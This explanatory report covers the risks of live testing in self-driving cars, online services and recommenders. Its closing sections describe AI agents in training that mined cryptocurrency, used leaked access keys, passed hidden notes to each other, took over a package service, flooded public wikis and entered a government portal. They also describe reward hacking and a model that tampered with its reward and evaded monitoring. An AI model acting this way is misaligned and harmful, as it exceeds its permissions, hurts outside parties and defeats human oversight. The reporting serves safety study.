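No comparable rate exists for supervised testing, because the companies do not publish their test miles in a usable form. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, according to Kalra and Paddock, which was too few to compare injuries.

Teoh and colleagues' data contain slight evidence that safety drivers prevent some crashes that the software would otherwise cause. They thought the automated car was, or might have been, the main contributor in 19 of 105 driverless crashes (18%) that the police might have heard about, compared with 4 of 53 (8%) with a safety driver. But the difference could be due to chance, or to companies using supervised and driverless cars on different roads.

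A supervised car's record reflects both the software and the driver, so it can't show how the software would perform alone. Developers study each takeover to estimate whether the car would have crashed without it. The fatal crash in Tempe showed that a driver's supervision can be worthless as a safeguard if the driver is inattentive.

California has long required companies to report disengagements, in which the automation stops driving or the safety driver takes over. Disengagement counts, like the intervention rates of robot arms, are a poor measure of safety, and a company can lower its count by testing on easy roads. California's collision reports, which began in 2014, are weak in a different way because they include collisions that cause any damage, however minor.

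California rules adopted in April 2026 should improve the data. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must report system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking, miles driven and more of their collisions. If companies report supervised and driverless miles separately, researchers could finally calculate a crash rate for each.

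### Deploying early or waiting

Kalra and David Groves, also at the research organization RAND, asked whether regulators should allow imperfect cars or wait for better ones. *The Enemy of Good* (2017) compares a policy of selling automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with a policy of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Leaving aside changes in total travel, the number of lives saved is roughly

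$$\sum_t M_t\,s_t\,(h_t-a_t)$$

where $M_t$ is the number of miles everyone drives in year $t$, $s_t$ the share driven by automated cars, $h_t$ the human death rate per mile and $a_t$ the automated one. Early deployment makes $s_t$ grow sooner. It may also lower $a_t$ faster, because developers learn from the additional driving.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of the 500 scenarios in detail.

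| Assumption or result | Early deployment | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sales begin | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when sales begin | 10% better than people | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario the cars are about 90% safer than people by 2035, only five years before the other scenario begins. Most of the extra lives saved therefore probably come from people switching to automated cars sooner, rather than from faster learning. *The Enemy of Good* found no scenario in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long run, although in some the two policies led to about the same number.

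This result depends on the model's assumptions. RAND describes the model as a way to explore hypotheses about adoption and improvement, not to predict them. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right moment probably lay between the two policies. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company and said this had not influenced the work.

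A more basic limitation for testing is that the model assumes cars are already safer than people, and testers do not know whether a prototype is. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, testers would need about 22 billion miles of driving to confirm from deaths alone that cars are 10% safer than people. A regulator who wanted to apply the early policy strictly would have to rely on less direct evidence, such as injuries.

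The ethical objection to third-party harm also applies to road testing, since pedestrians have not agreed to the risk and the lives saved may be other people's. Defenders of testing can reply that nobody consents to human drivers either, and that a safer car reduces the risk to other people from its first day. The second point holds only if the car is safer for everyone. Suppose human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, and automated cars driving the same distance kill 64 occupants and 26 pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths rise by 30% even though total deaths fall by 10%.

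Waymo's figures do not show such a shift. The company reports 93% fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians and 86% fewer with injuries to cyclists. Teoh and colleagues' smaller sample is less clear for cyclists because it contains only three such crashes, which is consistent with anything from a 62% reduction to almost four times the human rate. None of these figures covers prototypes with safety drivers, so the objection still applies to those vehicles.

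### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues note that the dragging probably added to her injuries.

A human driver had started the accident, and few drivers could have avoided a person thrown in front of them. The second movement was a software failure. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision because it clears the road, but Cruise's system did not recognize that this collision was more serious. Staying still would have been safer. Like the fallbacks in the previous section's accidents, the manoeuvre was meant to reduce danger but failed in a situation the developers had not prepared it for.

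A person at the wheel might have realized that the woman was under the car. Remote staff could have helped only if the car had waited for them.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company took its driverless cars off the road. The federal regulator later found that Cruise had not fully reported the crash. The important fact is what the car did after the impact. A crash rate would have been a poor warning of that behavior, because the database records the collision as one crash with an injury.

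### Limited areas and staged expansion

Companies usually begin testing on a small set of roads that they have already mapped. Low speed limits make collisions less severe. In Teoh and colleagues' comparison, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, versus 8% of human drivers' crashes. However, a good record on such roads is weak evidence of safety on faster ones. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have cited the restriction to mapped urban roads as a limitation of Waymo's data.

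On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site. The restriction covers both the passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

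Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every market. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second halt on California freeways in 2026. The regulator acted before anyone was hurt and without stopping Waymo's service on city streets, which is a good argument for staged permits. But Waymo had already expanded in stages, testing on closed courses and then on public roads, and this had not prevented the problem.

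California's 2026 rules require companies to test with a safety driver before they move to driverless testing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The state can also limit a fleet's size, speed, location or driving in bad weather. The rules allow autonomous heavy trucks on public roads for the first time, and Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that they require up to 500,000 test miles and a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

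By the $3/F$ rule, 500,000 miles without a crash would show only that a vehicle has fewer than about six crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the cities Teoh and colleagues studied had about four. The comparison is rough because trucks drive on different roads, but a vehicle could complete such a test without a crash and still be more dangerous than the average driver. The requirement is better suited to finding common faults.

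A 500,000-mile test has about a 10% chance of including a hazard that a car meets once every 5 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars covered roughly 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026, so they would meet such a hazard about three times a month. Expanding in smaller steps would limit how many people are exposed before engineers discover the problem, if each step lasts long enough for them to discover it.

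Finding a problem does not guarantee a fix. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. In November 2026 the federal regulator began to examine whether the repair had worked, since most of the reported incidents came after it.

Aurora and Kodiak are already testing self-driving trucks in California. They received the first permits in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

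### Simulated dangerous scenes

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't simply drive their way to safety and need other methods. One is to simulate rare and dangerous scenes, including the kind of adversarial traffic described earlier. If a scene of type $i$ occurs $f_i$ times per mile and the car crashes in a share $c_i$ of such scenes, then

$$\text{crashes per mile}=\sum_i f_i\,c_i$$

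A simulator can estimate $c_i$ from thousands of repetitions without hurting anyone. Waymo, for example, tests whether its software avoids collisions as well as a modelled driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard. This is a higher standard than the average human driver.

The values of $f_i$ have to come from real traffic. Supervised driving helps measure them even when nothing goes wrong, because the cars record how often people step into the road or workers close a lane. The sum also omits any scene that nobody thought to simulate. For example, simulated collisions that ended at impact would have missed what the Cruise car did next, however many were run.

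## Experiments on online services and their users

Live tests are easier to limit online than on a road. Engineers can expose 1% of users to a fault, compare them with another 1%, and often undo the change within minutes. Chaos engineering is a stress test in which engineers cause faults in a running service. Exploration also happens in the live programs that choose what users see.

### Injecting faults into a running service

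A large online service consists of many smaller programs that call each other over a network. Engineers protect it with timeouts, which stop one program from waiting too long for another, and fallbacks, which are default answers used when no reply comes. These protections rarely run, so engineers can't be confident that they work.

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes ChAP, a platform that Netflix built to test its programs. One example is a program that remembers where each viewer stopped watching a film.

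1. Engineers choose a measure of normal operation, called the steady state. Netflix mainly counts how many videos start successfully each second.
2. They state a hypothesis, in this case that people can still watch videos if the bookmark program fails, although they will lose their place.
3. They limit the blast radius. ChAP randomly picks 1% of active users to receive the fault and another 1% for comparison, and gives each group its own small set of servers.
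4. ChAP makes every call to the bookmark program fail for the first group, then compares the two groups.
5. It stops the experiment early if the first group does much worse. Netflix's usual monitoring data were about five minutes old, so ChAP used a separate count of video starts that arrived within seconds.

ChAP ran experiments only on weekdays between 9 am and 5 pm, when engineers were likely to be at work. Concurrent experiments could together affect at most 5% of the traffic in any of Netflix's three regions. A companion program chose many of the experiments automatically and skipped any it classified as unsafe, for example because the program under test had no fallback.

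The experiments revealed several badly set timeouts and some programs that mattered more to the business than their owners had intended. In one test, ChAP delayed replies by about 900 milliseconds. One program's waiting requests used up all its capacity for such calls, and for a while it gave only fallback answers. The engineers fixed this by shortening the timeout.

ChAP could imitate only one type of error at each point in the system. Netflix coped well in one experiment where a program returned errors, but it still had an incident when none of that program's servers appeared in the company's internal directory.

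Faults that affect few people are also hard to detect. Suppose one brand of television accounts for 0.1% of video starts and a fault prevents all of them. If video starts vary like independent random events, each group would need about 8 million of them before the drop was twice the size of the random variation. Error counts can reveal such faults sooner, but a single malfunctioning device can produce a very large number of errors. Basiri and colleagues had to substantially raise the error threshold for the automatic stop, which made it less sensitive.

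A later literature review, *Chaos Engineering* (2024), describes platforms that run such experiments automatically as part of a company's process for releasing software.

### Switching off a third of Honeycomb

Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, ran a much larger test. It rents servers from Amazon in three "availability zones", which are roughly separate data centres. It hypothesised that customers would notice little or nothing if one zone failed. Honeycomb's *Deploy on Friday?* describes more than a dozen rehearsals on copies of the service.

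The first rehearsal exposed a bug in a program that sends alerts. The program needed permission from any one of three servers before it could run, but it spent its whole 30-second limit trying to reach the dead one. Later rehearsals showed that customers with a private connection to Honeycomb could lose up to a third of their traffic. The engineers' workaround was to stop sending traffic to the zone just before the test.

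The engineers also wanted a way to abort the test quickly. They planned to disconnect servers from the network but leave them running. The management software could not easily add servers back after a long absence, so they decided to destroy the servers instead.

The rehearsals could not reproduce the load on the real service. The servers that receive customers' data usually used 20–30% of their assigned processing power on one of the copies, and 80–90% in production. Losing a third of the servers gives each remaining server 1.5 times as much work, which would raise usage to at most 45% on the copy but up to 135% in production. Honeycomb allowed these servers to use about 150% for short periods, which should have been enough. The engineers checked by shutting down a few production servers at a time, and eventually a third of them at once.

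Honeycomb ran its main test on a Friday just after the daily peak, because engineers would be at work. The company's *Destroy on Friday* reports errors on about 1% of requests, for about 31 seconds in total. The engineers blamed their workaround and their method of simulating the failure, so a real failure might not cause these errors. Some customers' queries were slow, and others failed and would have needed resubmitting. No rehearsal had revealed the query failures.

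The test also damaged Honeycomb's own monitoring, because a third of the servers that process the monitoring data were lost too. As a result, a graph appeared to show that the service had almost stopped receiving data, while Amazon's separate traffic figures showed that nearly everything was still getting through. An automatic stop that relied on Honeycomb's graph would have ended the test unnecessarily. Honeycomb's system for storing incoming data then took 11 hours to rebuild all its spare copies, and a second failure in that time would have been more dangerous than usual.

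### Outages caused by drills and checks

A 2023 test at GitHub, which hosts software projects, caused an outage. GitHub had opened a second facility to connect its network to the internet, and since January the facility had carried live traffic alongside the first. On 29 June, engineers tested whether it could carry the traffic alone. According to GitHub (2023), a configuration mistake prevented this, and the service went down for about 32 minutes in parts of North and South America.

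Engineers switched back to the first facility within two minutes of the alert. The outage lasted much longer because traffic took time to return to normal routes. A quick automatic stop would therefore have shortened the outage very little.

The test may still have been worthwhile. If the first facility had failed on its own, engineers could not have switched back to it. Suppose such an outage would have lasted four hours. The test then reduced expected downtime if the chance of that outage happening before anyone found the mistake another way was more than 32/240, or about 13%. Unlike a pedestrian near a test car, most of the people affected also stood to benefit from a more reliable service.

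Facebook (2021) explains that its October 2021 outage began during routine maintenance, when a command meant to assess the capacity of the network linking its data centres cut every connection instead. A tool should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it. The servers that tell other computers where to find Facebook could then no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew from the internet, as they were designed to do.

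The failure also cut off engineers' remote access and broke many of their tools. They had to go to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down. The incident is a borderline case of robustness testing, like the network scan in the chip factory, because the command was supposed to measure capacity without straining anything.

Facebook had long run "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It says these drills taught its engineers to restore services gradually, since a sudden return of traffic could have caused more crashes. However, no drill had simulated the loss of the entire network between data centres.

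Engineers can practise recovery without breaking anything that users depend on. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, protects its internal systems with its own products, so an outage could lock its engineers out too. Cloudflare reports that it set up backup access to 18 key services and that more than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April 2026.

### How a recommender explores

A recommender is a program that chooses which videos, posts or products each user sees. It learns from users' reactions, so it gets no data about items it never shows. Good new items can remain unseen while familiar ones become more popular. Exploration gives items whose appeal is uncertain a better chance of being shown.

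Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images, uses a method described by Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*. It adds a bonus to an item's predicted appeal:

$$\text{bonus}=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\beta n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times users have seen the item, $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus and $\beta$ sets how fast it shrinks.

In an invented example, $\alpha$ is 2 percentage points and $\beta$ is 0.01. An established image has had 9,900 views, and the recommender predicts that 4.5% of viewers will save it. Its bonus is 0.2 points, for a score of 4.7. A new image has a predicted rate of 3% and a bonus of 2 points, so it scores 5 and ranks first. If the prediction stays the same, the new image falls behind after 39 views. If the prediction was right, those views produce about 0.6 fewer saves than the established image would have. If viewers like the new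 image more than expected, its predicted rate rises and it stays ahead.

Thompson sampling instead replaces the predicted score with a random draw from the range of plausible scores. An item with an uncertain score has a wide range, so the draw is sometimes high and the item gets a trial.

### What exploration costs and gains

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, measured the effects of recommending videos whose appeal was less certain on one of the largest short-video platforms. They say that this often reduces engagement at first, but don't give a figure for the loss.

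An ordinary experiment would miss much of the benefit of recommending new videos, because if one group of users discovers a good video, the recommender can then show it to the comparison group. Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users, for instance by pairing 5% of users with 5% of videos. In one group, the recommender reserved some places for new and little-seen videos. A video lost its access to these places once it had attracted enough positive reactions, and the researchers counted only its success after that.

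Over three months, exploration raised the number of videos with more than 10,000 later positive reactions by 48%, and the number with more than 10 million by 54%. In another experiment, the team hid a random share of all videos from each user for four weeks. This reduced the number of satisfied daily users, which the team estimated with a model of survey answers, and the loss grew over time.

Su and colleagues conclude that exploration increases satisfaction by making more videos discoverable. Their conclusion is plausible, but hiding familiar videos may not be the exact reverse of finding new ones. A six-week test of Thompson sampling on 0.3% of traffic provides more direct evidence. The number of satisfied daily users rose, and users reacted positively to 1.25% more topics. At least in this test, the gain outweighed any immediate loss.

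Splitting the content can affect what participants watch. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) compares viewers who could see posts from only 10% of creators with viewers who could see posts from 70%. The 10% group finished 19% fewer new or little-seen stories and slightly more established ones. A gain measured on a small catalogue may therefore differ from the gain on a whole platform.

Pinterest avoids this by running a long comparison on the full service. One group sees nothing created after the comparison began, while the other sees new content but loses an equal amount of content at random. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that exploration did short-term harm, but better user retention later outweighed it.

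From 2024 to 2025, the benefit of fresh content, measured in successful visits, grew by 24% in North America and 49% elsewhere. If fresh content had raised successful visits in North America by 2% in 2024, for example, it would have raised them by about 2.5% in 2025. These percentages include the value of having new content at all, so they can't show how much exploration contributed.

Pinterest also tries to reduce the engagement it loses to exploration. It selects promising new items and drops an item once even an optimistic estimate of its appeal is too low. It also corrects its models' tendency to underrate new content, so good items need a smaller bonus. Each change had to keep lost engagement within a strict limit, similar to the limit on losses in a conservative bandit but without the mathematical guarantee.

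### When short experiments mislead

Limits on lost engagement are only useful if early results predict later ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months. The experts thought that effects rarely change direction over time, and that publications exaggerate how often they do because reversals make interesting stories. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

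Changes to content quality are an exception. Facebook stopped using some of its quality measures, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube recommended fewer "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months.

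A company that judged only by the first month's results would have approved Facebook's change and rejected YouTube's. Longer experiments can correct such mistakes, but they keep some users on the worse version for longer. Even over two years, activity is a poor measure of harm to users, since someone may spend more time on a service without being better off.

### Ramping up gradually

Companies usually release a change to a small share of users first, then increase the share in steps. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes this process at LinkedIn, with steps of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%.

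In a hypothetical example, a site has the same million visitors every day, and 0.5% of them normally encounter an error. The ramp-up proceeds in one-day steps, and engineers stop it if errors exceed the normal level by three times their random variation.

| Error rate with the change | When engineers catch it | People exposed | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | At the 1% step | 10,000 | 100 |
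| 0.6% | At the 5% step | 50,000 | 60 |
| 0.52% | Probably not by the 50% step | 500,000 or more | 182 or more |

In the first case, the 1% group would have about 150 errors instead of 50, an increase far larger than the normal variation of about 7. Releasing the change to everyone for a day would have caused 10,000 extra errors, compared with 100 in the 1% group. Gradual release therefore protects well against severe faults but poorly against slight ones.

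LinkedIn's method estimates the risk of expanding a change to a share $q$ of users as

$$R(q)=|\delta|\;g(r)\;h(q)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in a measure such as revenue among affected users, and $r$ is the share of traffic affected. The functions $g$ and $h$ return $r$ and $q$, or a set minimum if that is larger, so severe harm to a tiny group still counts. If a change cuts revenue among affected users by 2% and affects half of all traffic, the risk is 0.1% at the 10% step and 0.25% at the 25% step. A company with a risk limit of 0.1% would stop at the 10% step.

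A slow ramp-up can be riskier than a fast one. Suppose a change reduces revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of the site's traffic for two weeks exposes 1.4 days' worth of total traffic to it, while testing it on 50% for two days exposes one day's worth. Xu and colleagues say that at LinkedIn the longer test would miss the loss and the shorter one would detect it. After about a week, running a test longer adds little precision.

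In a replay of data from 484 past experiments, the method stopped 29% of them before the 50% step. The share in which it prevented harm may be lower, because the formula ignores the sign of $\delta$ and so also stops changes that improve a measure by a large amount. LinkedIn had also set the method to accept up to a 20% chance of expanding a change that exceeded the limit, because it had other ways to find bad experiments quickly.

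GitHub (2026) describes a ramp-up that went wrong. While moving traffic to Microsoft's cloud, GitHub had a stability incident on 21 May and paused the move for about a month. It resumed on 17 June, requiring the new environment to be verifiably healthy before each increase in traffic. The same day, a faulty configuration change made most of the leading AI models in GitHub's coding assistant unavailable in every region for 54 minutes. GitHub is now working to introduce such changes gradually too.

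### Do these practices prevent later failures?

Drills find real faults. They showed that Honeycomb's alert program and GitHub's second facility would have failed when needed. It is harder to show that drills make outages fewer or shorter. The accounts by Netflix and Honeycomb don't compare outage rates with and without drills, and companies that can afford drills may also have better engineers and equipment.

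The evidence for gradual release is somewhat stronger because the procedure itself limits exposure. Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *(Almost) Fail & Tell*, describe a faulty change at Meta that shut down running programs, including one that engineers needed to undo the change. Meta was releasing the change in stages, so the bug reached only one data centre. Engineers redirected users elsewhere, and most experienced only a short outage. Meta also credits recovery tools that it had tested beforehand, but nobody can observe how the incident would have gone without them.

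A backup that passes a drill may still fail later. Colette Alexander, who works on software resilience, lists "If you test it, it will work when it counts" as the first lie in *Three Lies We Tell Ourselves about Disaster Recovery* (2026), a set of slides published by USENIX. GitHub's experience gives some support to Alexander's point. GitHub had already worked on its backups, but it describes outages on 2 February and 5 March 2026 in which a backup was inadequate or did not work properly, though these involved different systems from the one in the 2023 test.

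Companies mostly publish successes, and those that sell reliability tools have a commercial reason to do so. GitHub's monthly incident reports are more useful because they also cover failures. A drill caused one of the two incidents in June 2023. None of the six incidents in June 2026 came from a drill, while three came from new releases or configuration changes. Neither report gives the number of drills GitHub ran that month, so readers can't calculate a rate of harm per drill from them.

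## AI agents whose training runs affected outside systems

In a chaos experiment, engineers choose the fault and limit how many users it can affect. Developers have less control over an AI agent that learns by trial and error, because the agent chooses its own actions and they can only limit where those actions take effect. In 2026 such limits failed repeatedly at OpenAI, and agents reached outsiders' accounts and websites.

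### How agents learn with real tools

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when software carries out some of that text as commands, such as running a program, editing a file or opening a web page. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an open-source coding agent called ROME, describes how developers train such an agent by reinforcement learning.

1. The agent receives a task, such as repairing a program, and a sandbox to work in.
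2. It issues a command, receives the result and issues another, often for many turns.
3. A grader scores the whole attempt, for example by testing the repaired program.
4. The training software adjusts the model to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Later attempts use the adjusted model.

The classic method for the last step is REINFORCE, and ROME's developers used a refinement of it. REINFORCE changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

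$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is the record of one attempt, $R(\tau)$ is its score, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a_t$ after everything it has seen so far, $h_t$. A positive score makes every action in the attempt more likely, whether or not the developers would have approved of it.

This does the most damage when a task is broken. Suppose a task needs a file that nobody supplied. In 1,000 attempts, the agent gives up 950 times and scores 0. In the other 50, it searches parts of the system it has no permission to use, and five of those attempts find the answer and score 1. Because all five rewarded attempts include unauthorized searching, the adjustment makes such searching more likely. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task as the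 designers intended.

Agents exploring during training can reach real services because useful tasks depend on them. Programmers install packages from public repositories, and researchers search the web. Developers can copy some of these resources into a sandbox but not the whole internet, so they leave a few controlled connections open. Training also involves so many attempts that rare actions are bound to occur. ROME's developers trained it on over a million recorded attempts. If one attempt in 100,000 ignored a restriction, a million attempts would include about ten that did.

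### Cryptocurrency mining on ROME's servers

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers training ROME, including attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals in several training runs.

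The developers then compared the alert times with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with attempts in which the agent was running code, and the model's logs contained the commands that had caused it. In one case, the agent connected the server to an outside computer in a way that could have let someone control the server remotely. The agent had also used the developers' processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

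The matching times and the logs are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, but they don't show why. *Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning. A mining program doesn't repair software, though, so it is hard to see how the reward would have encouraged mining. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing how often the model issued such commands before and after reinforcement learning.

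The known harm was to the developers, who faced wasted computing time, higher costs and possible legal trouble. A firewall outside the sandbox gave the first sign of the problem, which had not shown up in their usual measures of training progress.

In response, they wrote a program that hides traps in ordinary tasks. In one code-editing task, the agent can take a shortcut by changing protected system files. They then produced examples of safe ways to complete such tasks and used them in later training. They explain the purpose of these examples but do not report how often violations occurred afterwards, so their effect is unknown.

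### Messages between agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's incidents began with tasks that agents could not complete as intended. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in traces the events back to 8 May 2026, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents stored online but had no internet access. The agent tried to reach the internet through the internal service that supplied software packages. It failed, but left a file on the service.

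Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a missing protein database file. It left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload the file. From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they could do this without breaking in. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, partly by using information from the notes.

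On 13 May, an agent looking for the protein file used a Hugging Face user's access key that had been exposed on the internet. On 26 May, agents in a different research workload found six such keys and used them to set up a project and a small web application on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders of OpenAI's incident response did not learn how significant they were. On 26 June, agents taking a security test gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' heavy use brought the service down late on 4 July. Engineers later rebuilt it, which also erased the notes. The outage counts as harm from testing because the agents that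 caused it were taking a test, although agents in training had started the message board that the tested agents used.

### Did training reinforce the probing?

After the break-in, OpenAI searched the written reasoning, actions and results from millions of past attempts. In one training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in, agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on, especially when their intended tools were missing or broken.

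One agent had to recreate a software library by observing the original's output. It found a way to read the hidden original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

Agents sent each other unauthorized messages at a roughly constant rate during the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this behavior grew out of other training that taught models to cooperate through an approved tool.

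All of this fits the way REINFORCE works, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment. OpenAI had no otherwise identical run in which probing was not rewarded, and agents may also have probed more because they had become better at it. The company says only that the rewards may have contributed to the model's later behaviour. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had a few days on site and were asked to cover roughly the week of the break-in. The findings about May and June therefore rest mainly on OpenAI's own account.

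If OpenAI is right, the training did residual harm by making a model more inclined to probe, and that model later drove the break-in at Hugging Face.

### A dormant German wiki

Other OpenAI agents had permission to use the web, and they exchanged answers on public websites. The best-known site is DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. The Nightingale collective, a group of outside researchers, reconstructed what happened there. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the main dates.

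The agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in the following week. A moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so on 19 June agents made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. The agents' messages suggest that their tasks had a time limit and that they were saving each other work.

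Nolan reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Both figures come from the outside researchers, who attributed the posts to OpenAI because of account names, network traffic and visits from OpenAI's addresses. TechSpot noted that this evidence was not independent confirmation. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites.

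Researchers soon found signs of the agents on at least 12 more sites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). The agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a school teacher and exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a task on Iowa cancer statistics. They also used other people's access keys to collect crime figures from an FBI website. The researchers stressed that these figures were public and that the agents had not broken into a private FBI database.

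Accounts differ on whether the wiki agents were in training. Willison describes models in training working through a web research benchmark, while Nolan describes evaluation tasks. A benchmark can be used for either. In a test, the shared answers would only have made the scores misleading, but in training they could also have earned rewards and so made agents more likely to post on strangers' websites.

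The harm to each site seems to have been small, but it affected people who had no part in OpenAI's work. DseWiki's moderator had to remove pages while the agents added more, and did not know whom to ask to stop them.

### How long disclosure took

OpenAI's agents also entered an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that they accessed both public and non-public files. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* adds that OpenAI found no evidence that the agents accessed individual patients' records.

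Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the intrusion while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity. The intrusion therefore appears to have happened during training or evaluation, but it is unclear from the published accounts which. OpenAI told the government 84 days after the intrusion by emailing a public inbox.

| Activity | Start | When OpenAI noticed | When the public learned |
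|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in the package service | 12 May | Late May | August, from OpenAI |
| Posts on DseWiki | 24 May | Weeks before September, and possibly by 22 June | 4 September, from outside researchers and Reuters |
| Medicare statistics website | 18 June | Mid-August | 24 September, from the Australian government |

The June date for the wiki is an inference, based on the posts stopping abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and that some people in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

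OpenAI also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose them, although the EU's AI Act may have. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

OpenAI has since created its own disclosure framework. The first six reports appeared in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The incidents occurred during the training and evaluation of unreleased models and included hidden errors, misused credentials and files moved online, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the October batch included two incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" but did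 not discover or disclose for months.

During these delays, people whose access keys are being used by an agent don't know to cancel them. The delays also mean that any count of incidents from mid-2026 is probably still too low.

### Training a model on 80 flawed environments

A reinforcement learning environment is a task packaged with its sandbox, tools and grader. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suspected that flawed environments had contributed to incidents in which its models entered real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company tested this idea by deliberately training a model on flawed environments.

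The researchers trained a model comparable to Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's large models, on 80 of the company's own environments. Models had cheated in some of these during real training runs, and reviewers had found that the others allowed cheating. The researchers then placed the trained model in simulated security tests, some of them based on the Hugging Face break-in. Another language model simulated the computer system by generating the result of every command, so the trained model could not affect a real machine.

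In security simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal systems and those of outside companies. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward, gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. Neither the original model nor several publicly available Claude models behaved as badly in the same simulations. The trained model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader to satisfy, so an ordinary safety check could miss the problem.

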